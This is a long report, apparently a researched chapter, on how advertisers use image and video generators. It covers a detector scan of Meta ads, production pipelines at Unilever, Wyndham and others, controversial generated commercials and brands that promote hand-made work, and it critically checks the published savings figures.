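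Of the fakes that Resemble labelled, 70 per cent were photoreal, meaning they were made to pass as real photographs or footage, and 46 per cent showed a person. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files came with ad copy that mentioned AI. This count covered only the advertisers' own text, so it would have missed any notice that Meta placed beside an ad. Resemble also checked 971 files for provenance metadata, which records how a file was made, and found none.

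Even so, two is very few, and advertisers' stated views help explain why. In Advertiser Perceptions' *January 2026 Omnibus* (2026), only 17 per cent of respondents thought advertisers should disclose AI use every time. Fifty-two per cent thought disclosure was important when a law or platform policy requires it, and 40 per cent when an ad uses generated people or voices. New York and the European Union now require labels on some of these ads.

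Resemble sells detection software, so it benefits if people believe that undisclosed fakes are common. The last page of its report advertises its detection models. It calls the study independent, but it chose the companies, ran the detector and labelled the fakes itself. The count may still be right, but someone else needs to scan the same files with a different detector before it can be relied on.

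### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some AI files and wrongly flags some real ones. The hit rate is the share of AI files that it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real files that it flags. Then

observed rate = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

which rearranges to

true share = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

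The hit and false-alarm rates below are illustrative, not measurements of Resemble's detector. The observed rate is 8.9 per cent of 37,768 files in every row.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True share | Real files wrongly flagged | AI files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 4.3% | about 1,800 | about 80 |
| 95% | 2% | 7.4% | about 700 | about 140 |
| 70% | 0.5% | 12.1% | about 170 | about 1,370 |

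False alarms have a large effect because most of the files are real. Raising the false-alarm rate from 2 to 5 per cent cuts the estimate by more than 40 per cent. In the first row, more than half of the flagged files are real. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 8.9 per cent would produce Resemble's result even if none of the files in the library were AI-generated.

The formula should use the detector's rates on ads of known origin after Meta has compressed them. A vendor's accuracy figure for clean test images would probably be too high, because compression removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on.

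### Why the scan is so far below the surveys

Buyers in the IAB's 2026 survey estimated that about 25 per cent of their 2025 video ads involved generative AI, nearly three times Resemble's rate of 8.9 per cent. Detection errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because the detector would have to miss about two thirds of the AI files, even if it raised almost no false alarms.

Resemble's scan might well miss that many ads if most of them were only lightly altered. The buyers' figure includes AI-assisted ads, and a detector may find no signs of generation in a film that someone only cropped or cleaned up with AI. Advertisers may also count an ad as AI-assisted when a chatbot wrote the caption, but Resemble scanned only pictures and video.

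The units also differ. Resemble's main figure is a share of files, and its 37,768 files came from 15,433 ads, more than two per ad. If every flagged file had come from a different ad, about 22 per cent of the ads would have contained one. The real share must be lower, since some ads surely had several flagged files, but the difference in units alone could explain much of the gap.

The samples also differ, because the IAB surveys American buyers of digital video, while Resemble's data includes foreign airlines and still images.

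The scan's result is closer to the survey answers about whole assets. In January 2026, 24 per cent of Advertiser Perceptions' respondents reported using AI to generate entire assets. If those companies made as many assets each as the others and generated a third of them that way, generated assets would be 8 per cent of the total.

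## How brands, agencies and studios have built generators into their work

A generator makes a picture in seconds, but somebody still has to supply the right product, check the result and get the ad to the right audience. Companies that generate many ads have built a series of steps around the model to do this. Large consumer goods companies started first, and Unilever, which owns Dove, Vaseline and TRESemmé, has published a good deal about its process.

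### Unilever's production line

Unilever used to photograph the same product repeatedly because its social media agencies, television agencies, online shops and regional offices each needed their own shoots, according to NVIDIA's *Unilever Enhances Product Imagery Production With Digital Twins*. One product line could require thousands of pictures. For its beauty brands, the company now works in roughly five steps.

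1. Build a 3D model of the product. Unilever works with Collective World, a creative technology firm, to turn the design files for manufacturing the bottle into a 3D shape. They add materials that reflect light as the real ones do and wrap the print-ready label around the shape. Unilever calls the result a digital twin. One file holds every size, label and language version, and head office approves them all.
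2. Load the brand's rules. Each brand has a tool called BrandDNAi in each market. It looks up the brand's guidelines and the relevant regulations and restricts what the generator makes.
3. Generate. Marketers write prompts in Pencil Pro, a tool from the marketing company Brandtech Group, which makes images and video based on renders of the 3D model.
4. Publish. The assets go into paid social media, display ads and online shops.
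5. Use the results. Pencil collects performance data from Meta and TikTok, and the teams make more of whatever did best.

Digiday's *Inside Unilever’s AI beauty marketing assembly line* describes the middle steps, and Unilever describes the last.

Rendering software calculates each picture from the 3D file, so it avoids the slightly wrong labels that generators can produce. NVIDIA, which sells the 3D software, advertises "100% brand consistency", but that can only hold where the generator does not alter the rendered product.

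BrandDNAi uses retrieval, in which software finds the relevant passages in approved documents and gives them to the model along with the prompt. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model's weights, so when a country changes its rules on cosmetics claims, Unilever can update a document without retraining the model. A model can still fail to follow an instruction, so a person has to check the output.

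Selina Sykes, who leads marketing transformation for Unilever's beauty division, told Digiday in 2025 that the company wasn't generating any people: "We're doing it all around the product." Unilever began working with Brandtech in 2023, tested Pencil in early 2024 and spent much of the following year designing the studio and training people to use it. By 2025 the studio was running in 18 markets, and 25,000 Unilever staff had taken an AI course.

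Other parts of the company work differently. The home care division has put small design studios into its brand teams in seven cities, including Mumbai, Jakarta and São Paulo, and lets them choose their own AI tools. Closeup, a toothpaste brand, made more than 100 assets for four Asian countries in three days. Its brand director called this a shoot, so many of those assets were probably made with some help from AI rather than generated by it.

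Unilever has given several sets of savings figures, and they cover different things.

| What the figures cover | Assets | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D product models, across the company | One set of pictures where there had been five | Twice as fast | 50% lower |
| 3D product models, four beauty brands | No figure | Up to 65% faster | Up to 55% lower |
| TRESemmé in Thailand | No figure | Twice as fast | 87% lower |
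| Beauty AI Studio | 20 per campaign before, about 400 per product after | 30% faster | No figure |
| All content, 2026 against 2024 | 12 times as much | No figure | 90% lower |

The first three rows come from Unilever's own account of its product models. Part of the saving has little to do with AI. If five departments were photographing the same bottle, sharing one set of photographs would have eliminated four of the shoots. The Thai figure is also much better than the company's average, so it shows other advertisers only what one good market achieved.

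The last row, from Ohlemeier (2026), *AI Helping Unilever Create Product Content Faster*, can be read two ways. If the cost of each asset fell by 90 per cent, Unilever now spends about a fifth more on content than in 2024, because it makes twelve times as many assets at a tenth of the cost each. If the total bill fell by 90 per cent, each asset costs less than 1 per cent of what it did, which is much harder to believe.

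The twelvefold rise may not be due entirely to generators either. Unilever's chief executive, Fernando Fernandez, has called the old habit of making two or three expensive commercials a year "lazy marketing", according to Financial Mail's *Is this the end of the ‘lazy’ ad era?* (2026). He wants far more posts from creators, people whom brands pay to promote products on their own social media accounts. The number working with Unilever grew from 75,000 in 2024 to more than 500,000 in November 2026, according to More About Advertising's *Stranger than fiction*. If Unilever counts creators' posts as content, and each creator posted as often as before, output would have risen almost sevenfold without generators. Creators' posts are also usually much cheaper than studio shoots, so they would lower the average cost.

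Other large companies have given less detail. NVIDIA's *Into the Omniverse* reports that 3D product models cut the time and cost "associated with advertising" by 70 per cent at Nestlé and helped Moët Hennessy make more than 3 million variations at double the speed. Nestlé's figure presumably excludes media buying, since 3D models don't make ad space cheaper. In August 2025, Kimberly-Clark's chief executive, Michael Hsu, told investors that its Chinese business was making "maybe hundreds of ads a day" with AI, all in-house, Digiday reported. *Marketing's upper middle embraces AI creative production* (Bradley, 2026) describes L'Oréal as another early mover and reports that it spent $1.98 billion on AI in 2025. That sum probably covers far more than advertising.

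### Companies with smaller budgets

By the autumn of 2026, advertisers a tier below these had built similar systems. Bradley's examples are Wyndham Hotels & Resorts, the consumer health company Opella and the betting company BetMGM. None of them is small. Wyndham, for example, had a marketing and loyalty budget of $565 million in 2025.

AdExchanger's *Wyndham And Goop Are Using AI To Scale Creative And Avoid Burnout* describes how Wyndham's five-person in-house team makes versions of ads for Instagram with Adora's software. The team uploads photographs of Wyndham hotels and existing ads, and Adora's model makes dozens of variants. Wyndham's creative staff comment on them, which teaches the model the brand's style. One campaign had more than 90 variants for 15 audiences, so that business travellers saw beachfront resorts while likely road-trippers saw cheaper brands such as Days Inn. Because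 the variants are based on photographs of Wyndham's own hotels, guests are less likely to find that a hotel looks nothing like its ad.

After launch, Adora's software compares results and shifts impressions to the ads that do better. In one audience, beach pictures did 23 per cent better than pictures of food and drink, and the software began showing them more often. A difference of this size can be due to chance. If two equally good ads each get 5,000 impressions and one viewer in 100 clicks, each should get about 50 clicks, but the totals will often differ by 10 clicks, or 20 per cent. Software that reacts to such gaps will sometimes favour an ad that was only lucky. Wyndham's marketing staff watch the figures during the campaign and can change the targeting by hand.

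*More Ads Than Answers* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the results that Wyndham executive Mike Shiwdin reported to Digiday. He said the team makes 15 times as many assets as before and has cut the time for concepts, production and approval by 75 per cent. If he meant the team's total time, each asset now takes a sixtieth of its previous time. If he meant the time per asset, the team spends almost four times as many hours on assets as before, which would be a lot for five people. Shiwdin also said the rate of visits to Wyndham's site was six times better than the company's benchmark. Brinsa points out that Wyndham was raising its Instagram spending at the same time and that nobody has explained how the benchmark works.

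Opella has an 85-person in-house team that uses generators from the strategy brief to the finished animation. Nigel, the cartoon owl who advertises the allergy medicine Xyzal, is now generated. A cartoon mascot is fairly easy to generate because viewers don't compare him with a real owl. Julien Leterrier, who runs marketing technology at Opella, told Digiday that output had risen twentyfold to more than 20,000 pieces, which implies about 1,000 before. Most of the new pieces are versions of core assets for other languages and markets. Brinsa notes that nothing published connects them to extra sales.

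BetMGM spends around $160 million a year on media and has 120 people in its creative department. The department generates pictures and video with several tools, including Arcana, but doesn't use AI for anything that shows betting odds. "You can't hold AI accountable," Victor Gonzalez, BetMGM's senior director of creative, told Digiday. An ad with the wrong odds would be a false offer in a heavily regulated business. The company could avoid most of this risk by generating the background and adding the odds with ordinary software, as designers do with logos. It told Digiday that it also reserves some other production for people because it doesn't yet trust the tools enough.

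### Pencil, the tool behind several of these systems

Pencil's most prominent user is Unilever, and Brandtech's other customers include several with annual revenue above $10 billion. Will Hanschell, Pencil's chief executive, told Digiday that the fastest-growing group was companies with revenue below $1 billion, because "they culturally move faster".

Pencil can work with many generators, so when a developer retires one, customers can switch to another without learning a new tool or reconnecting their ad accounts.

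BCG (2025) reported that Brandtech's Pencil had made more than 2 million ads. For three of the world's ten largest advertisers, it had produced 235,000 pieces at 62 per cent lower cost and in 55 per cent less time, and the ads performed 40 per cent better on average. BCG doesn't explain what it compared them with, and it had a reason to choose customers with good results because it announced a partnership with Brandtech that year.

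In an interview with BCG at the 2025 Cannes advertising festival, Hanschell described clients who planned to use AI to adapt existing ads and to make "bottom of funnel" ads, which target people who are about to buy. They planned to leave brand-building campaigns with their usual suppliers. He told them they were wrong and that AI would make everything. More than a year later, Bradley's three companies still divided the work much as those clients had proposed. Wyndham hires the agency Havas, and BetMGM went outside for its campaign with the actor Jon Hamm.

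### The holding companies' systems

The agency groups have built their own systems, which staff use on clients' campaigns. WPP has WPP Open, which it says can plan, make and run campaigns. Omnicom has Omni, and Publicis has CoreAI. These systems typically combine consumer data, media planning and access to several generators, so a planner can define an audience and an art director can make pictures for it in the same system.

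Brand Innovators' *Marketers embrace AI & face its implications* reports that WPP tested WPP Open with 20 clients and claimed that four-person teams saved 14 hours a week and that creative and strategy development fell from four weeks to three hours. If 14 hours is the saving for the whole team, it is less than 9 per cent of a 160-hour week, while a cut from four weeks to three hours is about 98 per cent. Both claims could still be true if most of the four weeks was spent waiting for meetings and comments, or if development takes up little of a team's week. In either case, 14 hours is the better guide to how much labour the system saved.

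Some advertisers prefer using their agencies' systems to building their own. Jay Pattisall, an analyst at Forrester, told Digiday in 2025 that General Motors, Mondelez and Coca-Cola had all given this work to outside partners, including WPP, Publicis, Accenture and Monks. He expected companies that wanted to bring AI production in-house to first need agencies to install and run the tools and train staff. Nicole Greene of the research firm Gartner thought agencies might eventually have to hand the work over to in-house teams. In 2024 Mondelez thought AI could affect between 10 and 20 per cent of its "non-working" media spending, which goes on making ads rather than placing them, Digiday's *AI Briefing* (2024) reported.

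People at agencies mostly keep control of the idea. Ogilvy, a WPP agency, uses AI for ideas, variations and storyboards but holds that speed and volume don't produce work that connects with people, according to EMARKETER's *For Ogilvy, AI is a creative tool, not the creative* (2026). EMARKETER's *From fear to fluency* describes artists at the communications firm Edelman moving back and forth between generators, sketching and 3D modelling. The agency R/GA goes further, using AI to prototype both campaign concepts and simulated audiences.

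Independent agencies can't spend as much on software, and they tend to assemble a system from parts. Innervate's *AI-Readiness in Independent Agencies* (2026) reports a survey of 100 senior staff at independent agencies with revenue between $20 million and $1 billion. Seventy-six per cent of the agencies were adding AI to the software they already had, 53 per cent were connecting several tools and 44 per cent were building something of their own. More than half were taking at least three of the approaches on Innervate's list. Only 8 per cent considered themselves fully equipped to use AI at scale.

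In an article for Think with Google, Google's marketing magazine, one production team reported saving 50 to 70 per cent of the time across production and adaptation, and making 2.5 times as many assets with the same staff and hours. The two figures are consistent, because making 2.5 times as many assets in the same hours means spending 60 per cent less time on each. However, the figures are the team's own, and Google sells the generators.

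### Films and visual effects

Production and effects houses have used generators for individual shots as well as whole films. In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that the Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* contained the first AI-generated final footage in a Netflix original. The shot shows a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said Netflix's in-house effects group finished it ten times faster than it could have with conventional tools, which would have cost more than the show's budget allowed.

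Netflix never made the conventional version, so the factor of ten is an estimate. Sarandos's second point matters more for effects artists. If the series could not have afforded conventional effects for the collapse, the generator added a scene without taking work from them. This no longer holds once producers use generators for shots they would have paid for anyway.

Odd Global's 2026 film *Merino Deep Dive* was made for Zentera, a New Zealand wool company that wanted to explain to its partner brands how merino fibre performs. Arthur Machado, who founded Odd Global, and Ian Sweeney, who led the script, describe the order of work in Campaign Brief's *Zentera goes inside the merino fibre in new AI-produced film* (2026).

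Zentera supplied a brief, and Sweeney shaped the film through the script. Odd Global then developed the film's look and made key images, the stills that fix how each scene will appear. The client and the makers reviewed each step before the next began, and they agreed on the images before work started on the motion and the finished film. Machado compared AI to "a production department with its own process, controls and approvals".

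The subject suited a generator because much of the film takes place inside wool fibres, where a camera crew can't go, and the main alternative was animation. Sweeney also wanted to avoid passing off generated humans, animals or landscapes as real, and the team chose a simple, expressive style. Generators are harder to use for an advert that needs a believable family eating breakfast.

In 2021 Cassandra Brooksbank, a commercials director, pitched an AXE deodorant film through The Martin Agency in which a man's orange puffer jacket inflates with body heat and drenches a subway carriage. The idea was dropped because of the budget. In 2026 she made a 60-second version with Absurd, an AI filmmaking platform, according to gen-ai.news' *My AXE Commercial Died in a Budget Meeting* (2026). She wrote a treatment, cast the characters, scouted locations and drew up a storyboard before editing the clips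 in Adobe's Premiere. The film shows that one director can now make what a large advertiser once found too expensive, but she made it on spec, without a client's commission, so she didn't have to get it past a client's lawyers and brand managers.

Choosing clips is a large part of the human work. The filmmaker PJ Accetturo needed 300 to 400 generations to get 15 usable clips for a fully generated ad in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025). At that rate, someone who can recognize a good clip has to reject at least 95% of them.

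### Why published savings run high

The cases are good evidence of what companies can do and how they do it. Unilever, for instance, starts with a real product and Wyndham with a real hotel, and both use AI to vary what surrounds it. The cases are much weaker evidence of what a typical company saves, because nearly all the figures come from the advertiser that built the system or the supplier that sold it, and companies have little reason to publicise failed pilots.

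MediaLink, a consultancy, found that advertisers and agencies that had adopted AI cut their spending on creative production by 27 per cent, according to Digiday. Savings reported in published cases range from 50 to 90 per cent. Even if every company reported honestly, this gap could arise solely because those with the largest savings are more likely to publish. For example, if savings across all adopters followed a bell curve with a mean of 27 per cent and a standard deviation of 25 points, and only the most successful tenth published their results, the published savings would average about 71 per cent.

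Savings in hours are even harder to interpret. Birchall (2026), in *AI can do in minutes what marketing teams spent weeks on*, reports that a team saved 5,000 hours a month, roughly the working time of 30 full-time employees. Such figures are usually the number of tasks multiplied by the time each used to take. They can include tasks that nobody would have done without AI, such as the 300th version of a banner, and they often leave out the time people spend checking the output.

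Innervate's survey gives some idea of how large that omission might be. Asked to name their biggest difficulty in their own words, between 27 and 30 per cent of agency staff mentioned poor, inconsistent or off-brand output, or the work of correcting it. One marketing vice-president wrote that editing took "nearly as much time" as starting from scratch. Innervate sells software meant to solve this problem, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, just as Pencil's partners have an interest in large savings. Legal review adds more work. MarTech's *The hidden risks of auto-generated creative* lists copyright, false advertising and data breaches among the risks for marketers to consider before publishing a generated ad. In Innervate's survey, only 10 per cent of agencies felt very prepared to manage the legal and brand risks of generated work.

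## Commercials made with video generators and the public reaction

Most generated ads are banners and product pictures that get little public attention, but a few commercials by famous brands have started arguments well outside the advertising industry. Their makers usually explained their method, partly for publicity, and these accounts give some idea of how much human work a generated commercial takes.

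### The first cases, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022 Heinz's Canadian agency, Rethink, typed prompts such as "ketchup in outer space" into DALL-E 2. Most of the pictures looked like Heinz bottles, and the agency ran them as ads to suggest that ketchup means Heinz. Heinz then invited the public to submit their own prompts. The reaction was mostly friendly. Heinz was open about using the generator because it was the subject of the ad, and distorted bottles added to the humor.

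Coca-Cola's "Masterpiece", a two-minute film from March 2023, was made partly with AI. Henry Scholfield directed actors in a museum, where figures in famous paintings pass a Coke bottle along until it reaches a tired student. The effects house Electric Theatre Collective combined live footage and 3D animation with Stable Diffusion. The trade press largely admired the film.

In June 2024, at the Cannes advertising festival, Toys "R" Us showed a roughly one-minute film about its founder's childhood. The agency Native Foreign made nearly all of it with Sora, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. The work took a few weeks. The team cut hundreds of generated shots down to a couple of dozen and corrected some of them with conventional visual effects. Viewers noticed that the young founder's face changed from shot to shot, and many found the film creepy.

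The argument intensified that November, when Coca-Cola remade "Holidays Are Coming", its 1995 Christmas commercial with the red trucks. It hired the studios Secret Level, Silverside AI and Wild Card to make one version each. Marketing Brew (2024) reported that Silverside began work in June. Its staff generated stills with Leonardo, an image generator, and animated them with the video generators Luma and Runway. They made tens of thousands of frames but included few people in their version, because the tools still had trouble producing realistic humans. The other two studios did include generated people, and much of the mockery was about their fixed smiles. Alex Hirsch, the animator who created the television series *Gravity Falls*, joked that Coca-Cola is red because it contains the blood of out-of-work artists.

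### Four cases from 2025

Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events, bought a commercial spot during the NBA Finals in June 2025. It hired the filmmaker PJ Accetturo to make the most unhinged commercial he could. Accetturo had a chatbot write the prompts five at a time, because quality dropped in larger batches, and pasted them into Google's Veo 3, according to eWeek's *First Completely AI-Generated Ad Played During NBA Finals*. He worked alone and finished in two or three days. The Keyword's *Kalshi airs AI-generated ad during NBA Finals using Google’s Veo 3* reported that he later claimed more than 30 million views in three weeks.

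The full cost of the commercial is unclear. Kalshi told Michigan Public that prompting cost under $2,000 but declined to disclose Accetturo's fee. Accetturo put the saving at 95 per cent. Kalshi's Tarek Mansour thought a comparable commercial would cost at least $1 million, so a 95 per cent saving would leave a cost of at least $50,000. That is consistent with the prompting figure only if Accetturo's fee and other costs made up most of the total.

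Kalshi's finals ad a year later, in 2026, starred the basketball player Giannis Antetokounmpo and his brothers. Harrie (2026) reports in *Kalshi Debuted Its Giannis Antetokounmpo NBA Finals Ad* that it was inspired by the musical *Grease*, with rights from Paramount, and took under 30 days to produce. In July a Kalshi marketer told Fortune (2026) that the team's work was about 80 per cent intuition and 20 per cent AI. That estimate covers all of the company's marketing, but Kalshi, which became known for a generated commercial, evidently didn't decide to make all its big ads that way.

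The fashion brand Guess ran an ad with a generated blonde woman in the August 2025 issue of American *Vogue*. The agency Seraphinne Vallora made the image, and small print on the page disclosed that it was made with AI. Guess's co-founder, Paul Marciano, chose the woman's look from a set of drafts. The agency had five people making such models, took up to a month per job and charged clients of Guess's size up to the low six figures. At that price, the method isn't obviously cheaper than hiring a photographer and a model and renting a studio. Some readers threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and *Vogue* replied that the picture was an advertisement, not editorial work.

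In November 2025, Coca-Cola released its second AI-generated "Holidays Are Coming" commercial. Secret Level and Silverside AI made it with Sora, Veo 3 and Luma, according to Mondal in *AI is a force multiplier, says Coca-Cola's Pratik Thakar amid holiday-ad backlash*. The new commercial replaced the people in the 2024 film with animals. Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola seems to have learnt its lesson from the 2024 Christmas ad* describes this change as a response to complaints about the people. Thakar, who runs generative AI at Coca-Cola, considered the craftsmanship ten times better than in the 2024 film.

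McDonald's Netherlands released "It's the Most Terrible Time of the Year" on 6 December 2025 and withdrew it within four days. The agency TBWA\Neboko and the production company The Sweetshop made the 45-second film. It shows annoying relatives, a burnt dinner and a Christmas tree sending a man through a window, set to a gloomy rewrite of Andy Williams's "It's the Most Wonderful Time of the Year". A choir then urges viewers to hide in McDonald's until January. Ten people from The Sweetshop's AI unit worked on the film, and production took seven weeks. Mark Potoka and Matt Spicer, the directors first credited, resigned because the production had sidelined them.

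Viewers attacked the script of the McDonald's film as well as its use of AI. Many called the film cynical, a criticism they could also have made if actors had performed it. McDonald's explained the story by saying it had meant to show the stressful side of the Dutch holidays, and it acknowledged that many customers love the season. Nobody released a filmed version of the same script, so the ad's withdrawal can't show how much of the anger was about AI.

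### How many clips two of these films needed

Kalshi and Coca-Cola both published the number of clips they generated. Coca-Cola gave its figures in a making-of film that it released with the ad, according to TheWrap's *How Coca-Cola Made Its AI Christmas Ad With 5 Specialists*.

| | Kalshi, June 2025 | Coca-Cola, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clips generated | 300 to 400 | More than 70,000 |
| Clips used | 15 | Perhaps 30 (estimate) |
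| People generating and choosing clips | 1 | 5 |
| Time | 2 to 3 days | 30 days |
| Clips per person per day | 100 to 200 | About 470 |
| Human work on the results | Choosing, editing, music | Choosing, and refining the animals' shape, texture and eyes |

The estimate of 30 shots is based on a 60-second film that changes shot every two seconds. On that basis, Coca-Cola kept about one clip in 2,300, while Accetturo kept about one in 23. Much of the difference probably comes from the brief. Accetturo wanted chaos, so a strange face or an impossible movement mattered little. Coca-Cola needed the same trucks and animals to look right in every shot of a film that many viewers know by heart.

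If they worked every day, the Coca-Cola specialists each had 470 clips a day to get through, or about one minute per clip in an eight-hour day. They must have rejected most clips at a glance, or counted many small variations of the same shot as separate clips. According to The Grocer, the AI-generated voices in the making-of film describe shaping the animals, getting the texture right and working on their "big sparkly eyes".

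About 100 people worked on the campaign, according to Landymore in *Coke's New AI-Generated Ad Required 100 Staff and 70,000 AI-Generated Clips*, although Coca-Cola's publicity emphasised the five specialists. Both numbers can be right if the other 95 did work such as planning, approvals, editing and music. The larger number is the better one to compare with a traditional shoot, because counts for traditional productions also include producers and editors.

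### The Super Bowl and Christmas 2026

The vodka brand Svedka ran a 30-second commercial at the Super Bowl in February 2026 and promoted it as the first mainly AI-generated Super Bowl ad. Silverside AI, one of Coca-Cola's studios, made it. It stars two dancing robots, one of them a character from Svedka's older ads. Sazerac, which owns the brand, said that rebuilding that character and training a model on her expressions and movements took about four months. Accetturo needed only two or three days, which suggests that keeping a character consistent still took time. Many viewers disliked the ad.

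For Christmas 2026, Coca-Cola returned to live action in the United States with "Enjoy Joy", a commercial showing families and friends taking part in seasonal activities. *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign* (Kelly, 2026) and *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays* (Crawford, 2026) both present this as a change of direction after two years of generated films. The company has not described it that way. Its own *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026) does not mention AI and covers only American advertising. Coca-Cola may have reacted to the criticism, or it may have wanted a new film after remaking the 1995 one twice.

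### What people object to

Complaints about these films fall into four groups, and a brand can answer one without touching the others.

Many viewers think Coca-Cola's holiday films look bad. In 2024 TechRadar's *Coca-Cola faces backlash again for missing the spirit of the holidays* found flickering wheels, awkward lighting and uncanny humans. Its reviewer thought the 2025 film looked better but lacked emotional warmth. A student newspaper at Seton Hall University reported an estimated 24,000 dislikes and 3,000 likes on YouTube for the 2024 film, and 160,000 dislikes and 10,000 likes for the 2025 film. The share of dislikes therefore rose from 89 to 94 per cent.

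Others object that the films take work from people. Hirsch's joke was about this, and the objection applies however the film looks. Coca-Cola made it easier to raise by publicising how few specialists it had used. Daily Dot reported that one viewer contrasted Christmas as a time of giving and gathering with a company "bragging about how many people you didn't gather". The objection is strongest against a rich company that could easily pay for a shoot, and weaker against advertisers that couldn't, such as many small businesses.

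Complaints about deception concern what advertisers tell people. Guess disclosed that its model was generated, but in print small enough for many readers to miss. Disclosure can't resolve the other complaints and may draw attention to them. Coca-Cola was open about using generators in both of its films and attracted far more anger than advertisers who say nothing.

Some people accept generated ads in general but think they don't suit a particular brand or season. Coca-Cola has spent decades associating itself with people getting together, so a Christmas film with no people, or with artificial ones, seems contradictory to them. Luxury brands have a similar problem. In *Why luxury brands are selling a future without AI* (Rahmanan, 2026), Anat Keinan, a marketing professor at Boston University, said customers expect such brands to avoid cost-saving automation. Pinar Yildirim of the Wharton School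 saw more reason to automate ads that remind people to buy detergent than campaigns that build a reputation. Wyndham and BetMGM divide their work similarly.

### Brands that advertise their refusal

Some companies now use the absence of AI as a selling point. Few have promised as much as their publicity implies.

| Brand | What it has promised or done | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Promised in April 2024 never to use AI to represent real women in its ads | Generated products, backgrounds and text |
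| Aerie | Promised in October 2025 not to use generated bodies or people | Generated products, backgrounds and text |
| Prada | Made its Christmas 2026 campaign by hand | All later campaigns |
| Levi's | Made its Christmas 2026 film with clay figures | All later campaigns |

Dove and Aerie, an American underwear brand, have made real but narrow commitments. Both concern people's bodies, which matter most to brands that market themselves with realistic images of women. Dove's parent, Unilever, can generate thousands of product pictures without breaking Dove's promise. Its beauty division wasn't generating images of people in 2025, so the pledge apparently restricted it little at the time. The pledge will put Dove at a greater disadvantage if generated models become cheap and convincing enough for its competitors to rely on them.

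In November 2026, Levi's released "Let's Get Fuzzy", a 60-second claymation film about a yeti called Gus. Each second took four hours to film, according to Karlovitch (2026) in *Levi's claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft*, or 240 hours in total, not counting the time spent building the figures and sets. The film contains no promise about future ads, and in 2023 Levi's drew considerable criticism when it announced tests of AI-generated fashion models. The company had another reason to try something different, because its back-to-school campaign had brought in less demand than expected.

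Euronews' *Prada goes anti-AI for their new Christmas campaign* (2026) presented "Drawing Prada: Animated By Hand" as a response to brands that use AI and judged that the approach was working. The article appeared on 2 November, before Prada could have had any Christmas sales figures.

Other handmade campaigns may have little to do with AI, though journalists looking for a trend can easily count them as protests against it. The luggage maker Rimowa hired more than 30 artists for its 2026 Christmas film, and each puppet took around 200 hours. The accessories brand Strathberry spent about two and a half months building a miniature Scotland for a felt animation. Rahmanan found that neither company attributed its choice to a backlash against AI, and both were continuing earlier work with artists.

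Dior's Christmas film shows that it can be hard to defend a claim that an ad is handmade. Dior promoted *Christian Dior's Night in Color*, directed by the French animator Sylvain Chomet, as entirely hand-drawn. Within days, viewers were sharing frames in which characters seemed to have six fingers. The animation site Cartoon Brew, which had called the film hand-drawn in a headline, removed the description and apologised, and its writer found the evidence of AI compelling but not conclusive (Lang, 2026, *On The Use Of AI In Sylvain Chomet's Dior Ad*).

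Chomet and his producer, Aton Soumache, denied using generative AI. Soumache said the film took seven months and about 20 artists, six of them animators. He said the team used "automated interpolation", in which software produces the frames between two of an artist's drawings, for a very small part of the process. Chomet had another explanation for the fingers, saying that animators sometimes draw extra ones to suggest a hand in motion (Jones, 2026, *The Triplets Of Belleville director says AI wasn't used to generate artwork*).

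Both explanations are plausible, but they don't settle the matter. Lang (2026), in *Chomet Insists Dior Ad Was Hand-Drawn, But Acknowledges ‘Automated Interpolation’*, points out that only some interpolation tools use AI to synthesise frames, and that the filmmakers didn't name the software. "A very small part" could also refer to frames, shots or working time. If the tool was an AI model, the film is AI-assisted, which is far from AI-generated but also not "all hand-drawn". Dior could have avoided most of the trouble by describing the interpolation at the start. Dior and Rimowa both released behind-the-scenes footage, which helps to show that artists were at work but can't show that they made every frame.

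### What online anger can show

These cases show that large brands can put generated films on national television, that the work can take anywhere from two days for one person to months for a sizeable team, and that a company may withdraw an ad when enough people complain. They provide much less evidence about what most viewers think or buy.

The public reaction is hard to judge from YouTube figures. YouTube has hidden dislike counts since 2021, so outsiders typically estimate them from the clicks of people who installed a particular browser extension. Those people may be unusually critical. Even if accurate, the estimated 160,000 dislikes would be only 0.3 per cent of an audience of 50 million, and people who are indifferent to a soft drink commercial rarely rate it.

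Counts of online conversation have the same weakness, although they cover more than one site. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions*, the media intelligence firm CARMA found that the positive share of posts about Coca-Cola fell from 23.8 to 10.2 per cent after the 2025 film, while the negative share barely changed, from 31.4 to 32 per cent. Praise seems to have given way mostly to neutral comment. But these are shares, so if the ad tripled the number of posts, it also roughly tripled the number of negative ones.

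Recruited viewers have responded differently from online commenters. Forrester's *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point* reports that people who weren't told about the AI gave the 2024 films nearly full marks in a panel test. Search data also suggests that fewer people are interested in the subject than the headlines imply. Crawford cites research by Spate, which tracks searches on Google, TikTok and Instagram and rates "AI slop" as low in popularity, below "craft night" and "hand pulled noodles". However, people may dislike generated ads without searching for that phrase.

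A list of famous controversies also overstates how often generated ads cause trouble, because journalists write about ads that cause controversy, and ads that nobody recognises as generated rarely cause any. Resemble AI's scan flagged thousands of files on Meta alone, but very few generated ads have become news stories.

None of the companies has published sales figures that isolate the effect of its film. Coca-Cola made a second generated film after the anger of 2024, so it presumably saw no serious damage from the first in its own data. Its return to live action in 2026 could mean that the second film did some harm, but it could also have come from a change of taste or staff. Christmas sales of soft drinks also depend on prices, promotions and what competitors do. To isolate the effect of the generator, Coca-Cola would have to show a generated film in some regions and a live-action version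 of the same script in others, and compare sales.

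## Experiments on making ads with an AI partner

Coca-Cola has not published such a comparison of its films, but researchers have run controlled experiments on people who make ads. They randomly assign some people to work with AI, so a clear difference between the groups is unlikely to come from keener or more talented people choosing the AI.

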